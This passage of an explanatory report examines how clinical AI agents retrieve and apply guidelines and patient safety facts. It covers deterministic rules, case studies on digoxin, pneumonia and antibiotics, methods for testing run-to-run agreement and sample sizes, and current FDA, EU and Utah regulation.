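A developer can also restrict what the agent writes after it has found a guideline. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on guidelines from an NHS trust in Somerset, University College London Hospitals, and NICE, which issues national guidance for England. The model first chooses one guideline. It then reads a version with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Code copies those lines into the answer, so the model can't invent a dose.

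Three clinicians judged answers to 96 questions about the London guidelines. They compared line selection with prompting the same model to copy the smallest safe set of sentences, including anything critical to safety.

| Clinicians' judgement | Line selection (%) | "Smallest safe set" prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5 | 51.0 |
| Minor omission | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| Major omission | 0 | 16.7 |
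| Minor addition | 22.9 | 12.5 |
| Major addition | 6.2 | 1.0 |

The prompt that asked for safety information led to major omissions in 16 of the 96 answers, probably because it also asked the model to be brief. Line selection produced no major omissions, although with 96 questions the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Its answers averaged 109 words instead of 45. On the much longer NICE guidelines, answers from one model averaged 441 words, and only about 15% of those words matched the reference answer. A doctor in a hurry might miss the important line in an answer that long.

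Copying guarantees accurate wording, but the model can still choose the wrong lines. The clinicians judged four of the 96 line-selection answers irrelevant. More importantly, a guideline line recommending amoxicillin is wrong for the woman with pneumonia even when quoted exactly, so the agent needs her safety facts as well as the guideline.

### Guidelines that run as code

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) move the decision out of the language model. In their system, MedDEx, the model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of values, such as whether a tumour has a certain mutation. Code uses these values to follow the guideline's decision tree, so the same values always lead to the same branch. The model then writes a plan using only the options that the tree allows.

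MedDEx outperformed systems in which the model applied the guideline itself. On one benchmark, with the small model Qwen3-8B, MedDEx reached the guideline's conclusion 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best of the other systems. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 92.2% and 75.0%. On another benchmark, the advantage was less than half a point with either model, because the guideline often left several options open and the model still had to choose. MedDEx needed two model calls per case on that benchmark, compared with about 21 for a system of cooperating agents.

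In lung cancer cases, the approach was limited because the rule was correct but most of its inputs were wrong. Code calculated each cancer's stage from details the model had extracted about the tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread. The calculated stage was exactly right in at most 31.9% of cases, which was still better than the other systems. In one set of Chinese cases, the score for agreement with the reference treatment plan was 71.0 when the researchers supplied the correct stage and 60.5 when the system worked it out. All the models in these tests had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a frontier model would probably extract the details more accurately.

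Someone also has to turn each guideline into code. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help draft the rules, then checked them with automated audits and example cases and reviewed them by hand. This lets people find the language models' mistakes before the rules are used for patients. But any mistake they miss affects every patient who reaches that branch of the rules, and each new edition of the guideline needs another round of review.

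A guideline also can't cover every patient, so the code needs a way to give no recommendation. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection. The rules have a stated scope and conditions under which they give no recommendation. For the woman with pneumonia, a missing kidney test result would be a good reason to withhold one.

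### A fixed rule for digoxin poisoning

Code can also check a case independently of the model's conclusions. An experimental pharmacy system, tested on fictional patients in early 2026, shows why this can be necessary. Six language-model agents prepared a care plan for a pharmacist. One wrote the plan and another looked for reasons to object. The system marked a case green, for routine, if the reviewing agent agreed with the plan, and usually yellow or red if it objected.

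One of the patients was an 82-year-old man with heart failure who took digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not much higher than its effective one. His blood digoxin level was 2.1 nanograms per millilitre, and toxicity is likely at 2.0 or above. He also had nausea, confusion, a slow pulse and yellow-tinted vision, a classic sign of digoxin poisoning.

In 6 of 16 runs, the reviewing agent agreed with the plan, and its agreement alone would have marked the case green. In one of these runs, the plan was good. It identified the poisoning and recommended urgent assessment, so the reviewing agent had little to object to. Because the system used the agent's opinion of the plan to measure how ill the patient was, a better plan could make a poisoned patient look less urgent.

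The developer added rules that read the blood level and symptoms directly from the record. If the level is toxic and the patient has matching symptoms, the rules mark the case red, whatever the agents conclude. A less serious finding, such as an interacting drug, makes it at least yellow. These rules can only raise the urgency.

When the rule finds a concern, code now also fetches a fixed list of required digoxin documents by filename. In an earlier test, similarity search had failed to return the digoxin dosing tables for a patient with severe kidney disease, even though they were in the store.

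The developer tested the system in 81 runs on only four patients, and designed many of the rules in response to failures on those same patients. The tests therefore show that the code runs as intended, but not that it would protect other patients. The detailed drug rules cover only digoxin and warfarin.

The published rule for digoxin also appears in two inconsistent versions. A summary table classifies a case as red only if there is a toxic level, symptoms and an interacting drug, while the step-by-step version requires only the level and symptoms. A poisoned patient with no interacting drug would be red under the step-by-step version but might be only yellow under the table.

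### Incomplete rules and wrong data

Rules in routine use also have gaps. *Performance of clinical decision support algorithms related to renal drug dose adjustments* (2023) evaluated a Swiss hospital's alerts for drugs that need care in kidney disease. No alert fired for a patient who didn't need it, but the share of patients needing an alert who got one ranged from 45.2% to 100%, depending on the alert. The lowest figure was for anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, because a setup error left some of the relevant drugs out of the rule. An agent that relied on this rule would miss more than half of the patients who needed the alert, and it would miss the same ones on every run.

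A correct rule can also miss patients if it is applied to the wrong part of the record. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, examined 28,582 intensive care stays. In 29.9% of them, laboratory results showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, and the patient received a drug that a medical database lists as contraindicated for that problem. A rule based only on diagnosis codes for kidney disease would miss patients whose kidney problem appeared only in their laboratory results. Some of these prescriptions may have been appropriate, since doctors sometimes accept a known risk and the database gives only general warnings. Still, the finding is a good reason to compute the required set from test results as well as codes.

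Rules can fail without anyone noticing. In the pharmacy system, a rewrite of the code accidentally removed a check for a dangerous interaction with warfarin. The developer had also written a function to calculate patients' ages but had not connected it to the agents. They kept calculating ages themselves, and gave one patient's age as 85 on one run and 86 on another. A hospital therefore needs to test that each rule is correct, that it runs, and that its result reaches the model.

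Even when a rule works, a busy doctor can dismiss it if it only shows an alert, and frequent unnecessary alerts make that more likely. If an allergy rule fires on 100 of every 1,000 prescriptions and two of those would cause serious harm, doctors would see 49 unnecessary alerts for each important one. Blocking the prescription stops doctors from ignoring the rule, but it can also block a drug the patient needs, such as penicillin for someone whose allergy a specialist has ruled out. A compromise is to block the prescription until a clinician records a reason for overriding the rule.

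Constraints can also make ordinary answers worse if they replace the model's search entirely. In the ClinSeekAgent experiments, frontier models scored about two points lower when a fixed rule selected the evidence than when they searched for themselves. Adding a short set of required items to the model's own results keeps most of the benefit of flexible search, though the added items take up space in the prompt and may distract the model.

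### Evidence the model retrieves but doesn't use

Even when a constraint on retrieval puts a fact in the prompt, the model may not use it. In the MedGraph experiment, the needed safety fact was present for 88 of 89 questions, yet accuracy on a larger set of 180 safety questions was only 4.4 points higher with the added list than without it. Finding the safety fact was clearly not the only problem, though some of the errors may have come from other missing evidence.

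Du and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They wrote questions that a model can answer only by combining a patient's test results or X-ray reports with a known fact about a drug. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, chose the evidence. In 99.7% of the questions where the condition and the drug were actually related, the evidence contained the full link between them.

The model's answers had an AUROC of 0.731, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question where the link exists than to one where it doesn't. If the evidence for questions where the link doesn't exist contained no link, a program that checked for one would have scored almost 1. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how the model used the evidence rather than from retrieval.

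The model did rely partly on the evidence. In another test, it ranked five drugs and put the right one first 57.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When Du and colleagues deleted the one fact that held the answer, or replaced or shuffled the evidence, its accuracy fell to between 18.5% and 29.9%. Even with the evidence intact, it chose the wrong drug more than 40% of the time.

Correct calculations can be wasted in the same way. Apolitical's *An exploratory case study of vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring* describes a tool for adjusting doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The calculations done in ordinary code were right every time, but the system as a whole still recommended a dose above a preset safety threshold in 17% of cases.

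A final check on the recommendation can catch some of these errors. For the woman with pneumonia, code can compare the recommended drug with her allergies and block amoxicillin, if it has a list that identifies amoxicillin as a penicillin. Checking the agent's written reasoning is harder. The pharmacy system requires certain words, such as "hemorrhage", in the plan for a patient on blood thinners who has fallen and become confused. This catches a plan that never mentions bleeding, but a plan that mentions hemorrhage and dismisses it for a bad reason would pass.

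Suppose, as before, that a search finds the penicillin note on 40% of runs and that the model always recommends amoxicillin when it doesn't have the note. Suppose also that the model avoids penicillin 95% of the time when it has the note, and that the final check catches 99% of the remaining mistakes when the program has the allergy information.

| Set-up | Chance that the amoxicillin recommendation gets through |
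|---|---|
| Search alone | 62% |
| Code always adds the note | 5% |
| Code adds the note and checks the recommended drug | 0.05% |
| The same, but the program has a 5% chance of not knowing about the allergy | About 3.1% |

Adding the note removes most of the risk, but the model still misuses the note 5% of the time, so better retrieval alone cannot lower the risk below 5%. The final check lowers it much further. But in the last row, the required set and the final check rely on the same allergy list, so a missing entry makes both fail. The agent then sees the note only if its own search finds it. A second check helps more if it uses a different source. The simplest source is the patient, since a nurse can ask her before the first dose whether she has ever reacted to an antibiotic.

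## What should be tested before such a system is used on patients?

If the agent recommends amoxicillin to the woman with pneumonia, it may have failed to retrieve the penicillin note, or retrieved it and not used it. A test that scores only the final advice can't distinguish these faults, so a hospital has to test retrieval and answering separately.

### Four experiments on the same patients

Before testing the agent, specialists should write down which items it must retrieve for each test patient and which treatments are acceptable. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 to list the cost-related points that a surgeon should discuss with each of 80 patients before a knee replacement. Experts had fixed a list of 569 necessary points before the model saw any records, so its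 output couldn't influence the standard.

| Experiment | What the tester changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | How much the path and the advice vary by chance |
| Reword | The case description or the developer's instructions, one at a time | How much wording adds to that variation |
| Freeze the evidence | Only the run of the answering model | How much the advice varies when retrieval can't |
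| Remove a safety fact | One item in the frozen evidence | Whether the advice depends on that fact |

To freeze the evidence, the tester saves what the agent collected on, for example, five ordinary runs for one patient. The model then answers five times from each saved collection, with the items in their original order. Suppose two answers disagree 12% of the time when they are based on the same collection and 20% of the time when they are based on collections from different runs. Retrieval then accounts for about 8 points of the disagreement, and the other 12 would remain even if the search were perfectly repeatable. In the ClinSeekAgent experiments, most of the variation in text answers also remained when the evidence was fixed.

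For the removal test, the tester deletes the penicillin note from a frozen collection and compares the advice with and without it.

| Advice with the note | Advice without the note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids penicillin | Recommends amoxicillin | The model uses the note |
| Avoids penicillin | Avoids penicillin | Something else already rules out penicillin, or the model rarely recommends it |
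| Recommends amoxicillin | Recommends amoxicillin | The model ignores the note |

The tester should run each version several times, as in the rewording experiment, and should also delete an irrelevant item, such as an old eye test, as a control. If deleting it changes the advice as often as deleting the penicillin note does, the model is probably reacting to any change in its prompt.

A separate test is to delete the note from the memory store itself. The agent can then no longer know about the reaction, so the test is whether it reports that the patient's allergies haven't been recorded or concludes from the missing record that she has none.

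### Measuring agreement

Suppose the agent runs four times on the woman with pneumonia, and her reviewers would accept either levofloxacin or doxycycline.

| Run | Items collected | Recommendation | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X-ray report, guideline, penicillin note | Levofloxacin | Yes |
| 2 | X-ray report, guideline, penicillin note, earlier chest infection | Levofloxacin | Yes |
| 3 | X-ray report, guideline, earlier chest infection | Amoxicillin | No |
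| 4 | X-ray report, penicillin note | Doxycycline | Yes |

Overlap, which statisticians call the Jaccard index, is calculated as it was for walks through the memory graph. Runs 1 and 2 together collected four different items and share three of them, so their overlap is 0.75. The average over all six pairs of runs is 0.57. Runs 2 and 3 also have an overlap of 0.75, but the item missing from run 3 is the penicillin note. Counted separately, the note appears in three of the four runs.

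Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of runs that reach different conclusions. Only runs 1 and 2 recommend the same drug, so five of the six pairs disagree, or 83%. If the tester compares only whether the recommendations were acceptable, three of the six pairs disagree, or 50%. The 50% figure is more relevant to patient safety, but the 83% figure is closer to what a doctor who asked twice would notice.

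The third measure, pass^k, is the chance that k runs on the same patient all succeed. The tester estimates it from n runs by dividing the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. Three of the four runs succeeded here, so pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6, pass^3 is 1/4 and pass^4 is 0. A different measure, pass@k, counts a patient as a success if at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep one that works, but not a doctor who asks only once.

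Testers have to calculate pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, for each patient and then average the results. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the patients and succeeds on half its runs for the others. Its average success rate is 75%, and its pass^3 is 56%. Cubing the average would give 42%, which is too low because all the failures occur in the same half of the patients. k should reflect how the hospital uses the agent. If doctors consult it ten times during a patient's stay, and each consultation independently has a 99% chance of success, all ten will succeed for only about 90% of patients.

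Ma and colleagues found that a single average can hide a lot. They ran 24 of their cases three times and checked which of 180 necessary points the model's list covered each time. The lists were model output rather than retrieved items, but the measures work the same way for both.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Points covered on each run | 149, 151 and 150 of 180 (about 83%) |
| Overlap between two runs | 0.81 to 0.82 |
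| Points covered on at least one run | 171 of 180 (95%) |
| Points covered on all three runs | 126 of 180 (70%) |

The coverage rate barely changed between runs, but the model left out different points each time. Safety events, such as invented details about the patient or false reassurance about costs, also varied between runs. The researchers counted them in three, four and three cases on the three runs, and their figures for agreement between runs imply that five different cases had a safety event on at least one run. Testing each case once would have found three or four of those five.

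### How many patients a test needs

Serious harm may be too rare for a small test to find. If each trial independently has probability p of producing harmful advice, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When none is seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Independent trials, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
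|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system could complete 300 trials without a harmful result and still harm nearly one patient in 100. Showing that the rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none produces a harmful result, or about 47,000 if one does. A doctor who spent five minutes on each recommendation would need 2,500 hours to review 30,000 of them.

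Reruns of one patient are not independent trials, so rerunning a few cases many times cannot replace testing many different patients, even though it takes less of specialists' time. Suppose 1% of patients have an allergy recorded in a way that the agent always misses. If a tester runs 30 patients 1,000 times each, there is a 74% chance that none of them has such an allergy. All 30,000 results could then be clean even though the true rate of harm is 1%. If the tester instead ran 30,000 different patients once each, about 300 would reveal the fault.

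Errors that only partly repeat across runs on the same patient give an intermediate result. By the formula used earlier for majority voting, if errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Ten runs on each of 100 patients are then equivalent to about 180 independent trials, and observing no errors would give an upper bound on the error rate of roughly 1.6% rather than 0.3%. Reruns are still needed to measure how much the advice varies, but a handful per patient is usually enough, and the remaining runs should be used to test more patients.

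Choosing patients deliberately reduces the number a test needs. If 2% of patients have a safety fact that appears only in an old note, a random sample of 300 would include about six. A tester could instead assemble 300 patients with such a fact. If the agent handled every one correctly, the error rate among these patients would probably be below 1%, and errors of this kind would affect fewer than about 1 in 5,000 patients overall. This assumes that the 2% estimate is right and that the chosen cases are as difficult as real ones. It also covers only this kind of harm, so a test for wrong doses in kidney disease would need its own patients.

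### What code makes unnecessary to sample

A tester can often check a rule in ordinary code completely. The digoxin rule described earlier depends on whether the blood level is toxic, whether the patient has symptoms and whether the patient takes an interacting drug. Running all eight combinations of these yes-or-no conditions would show which of the two published versions the program follows. The tester would also try values on either side of the limit, missing results and results in the wrong units.

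Once tests or a proof show that the program always adds the required set to the prompt, nobody has to run thousands of searches to measure how often a listed allergy is included, or repeat them for each new model version.

Testers still need a sample of patients to find out whether the list contains the woman's penicillin reaction and whether the model follows the warning it receives. A final check in code on the recommended drug also reduces the sampling needed here, because testers can test it with every drug on the hospital's formulary against every recorded allergy.

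### What published studies have tested

Most researchers have not tested retrieval separately. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 studies of medical systems that answer from retrieved text, with searches up to May 2026.

| What the researchers evaluated | Studies |
|---|---|
| Retrieval, separately from the final answer | 47 of 157 (30%) |
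| Safety, by a formal method | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| Whether the evidence supported the answer | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| Use in a clinical workflow, prospective study or deployment | 17 of 157 (11%) |
| Retrieved paths or other intermediate results, in systems that use a graph | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| How well the graph was built | 6 of 27 (22%) |

In the other 110 studies, a wrong answer could have come from bad retrieval or from misuse of good evidence, and the published results would not show which. Some of the 45 studies in the safety figure used fairly loose methods. In 22 of them, the main method was a general rating of safety or harm by experts or a language model. Only ten relied mainly on specific outcomes, such as a contraindicated drug or a missed emergency. Zhao and colleagues did not count how many studies measured agreement between repeated runs.

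In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies that compared models with the specialist meetings that plan cancer treatment. Only nine studies asked a model the same question more than once, and only three fully reported settings such as temperature. Four distinguished clinically important disagreements from minor ones. In the other 27, a small difference in dose could count the same as the wrong kind of treatment.

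Shyr and colleagues offer the most developed method for measuring such variation. They gave three models 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, using five prompts that each asked for a different style of diagnostic reasoning. They ran each combination 100 times, producing 912,000 answers. They scored repeatability across runs of the same prompt and reproducibility across the five prompts, each in two ways. The semantic score compares the meaning of answers using embeddings. The internal score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

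Repeatability and reproducibility scores could be compared with accuracy for one of the models, ChatGPT-4. Repeatability did not differ significantly between right and wrong diagnoses for four of the five prompts, and reproducibility did not differ either.

The scores would need changes before a hospital could apply them to a clinical agent. The semantic score relies on embeddings, which handle negation poorly. The internal reproducibility score compares only how uncertain the model was under each prompt. If one prompt led to 90% meningitis and 10% migraine, and another led to 10% meningitis and 90% migraine, the entropy would be identical and that part of the score would be perfect. Shyr and colleagues also gave the models each case in full, so their tests didn't involve any searching that could vary. For an agent, counting required items and acceptable decisions is simpler and measures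 the risk more directly.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the first question is whether the software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from January 29, 2026, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To be excluded, software must, among other conditions, support a health professional and let that person "independently review the basis for the recommendations", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm Frier Levitt says the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that the agency also considers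 time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether independent review is realistic.

Independent review is a weak safeguard against a missed item, because the material the doctor reviews does not include any note the agent never opened.

A separate 2025 FDA draft on devices that use AI comes closest to requesting run-to-run agreement. Shyr and colleagues, who took their definitions from it, report that it recommends measuring both repeatability and reproducibility. The draft was explicitly nonbinding, and because it concerned devices, it would not apply to software that qualifies for the exclusion. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that covers evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA asks for comments on the paper, which sets no requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's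 Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet. They include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy, according to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties. For AI built into medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For stand-alone systems in other listed high-risk areas, they start on December 2, 2027.

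None of those duties is specifically about agreement between runs. Article 15 of the Act requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, but an agent could arguably meet that requirement by keeping its average accuracy steady while its advice to individual patients changed. European technical standards may provide more exact tests. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The logging duty could also help, since a hospital needs records of retrieval paths to compare them.

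The United Kingdom regulates medical software under its general medical device rules. Its regulator, the MHRA, is still working on a framework better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The MHRA does not appear to require run-to-run agreement. For now, a hospital in any of these places that wants to know an agent's pass^k will probably have to ask the developer or measure it itself.

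### Utah's acne pilot

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can limit the harm from errors that testing has missed. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health's AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system must choose from a short permitted list, so an error in its reasoning cannot lead it to prescribe any other drug.

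Physician oversight loosens in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review). The last column applies the arithmetic above to each stage.

| Patients | Physician's role | 95% upper bound if reviewers find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
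| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These numbers are enough to find a common fault but not a rare one. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but would not be for an agent that chooses antibiotics in hospital, where a 0.6% error rate would affect six in every 1,000 patients. The bounds also assume that the physicians notice every error.

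A longer list also means fewer reviewed patients for each treatment. Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. That is more review than in the acne pilot, but it averages under seven patients per drug if each patient renews one. With a list of five treatments, 500 patients would average 100 per treatment.

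Staged review of this kind can't measure repeatability, because each patient normally goes through the system once. A hospital using this approach for a clinical agent could rerun some reviewed cases without showing the extra results to anyone treating the patient. It should also restart the count whenever the model or memory changes, since 500 good decisions by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.
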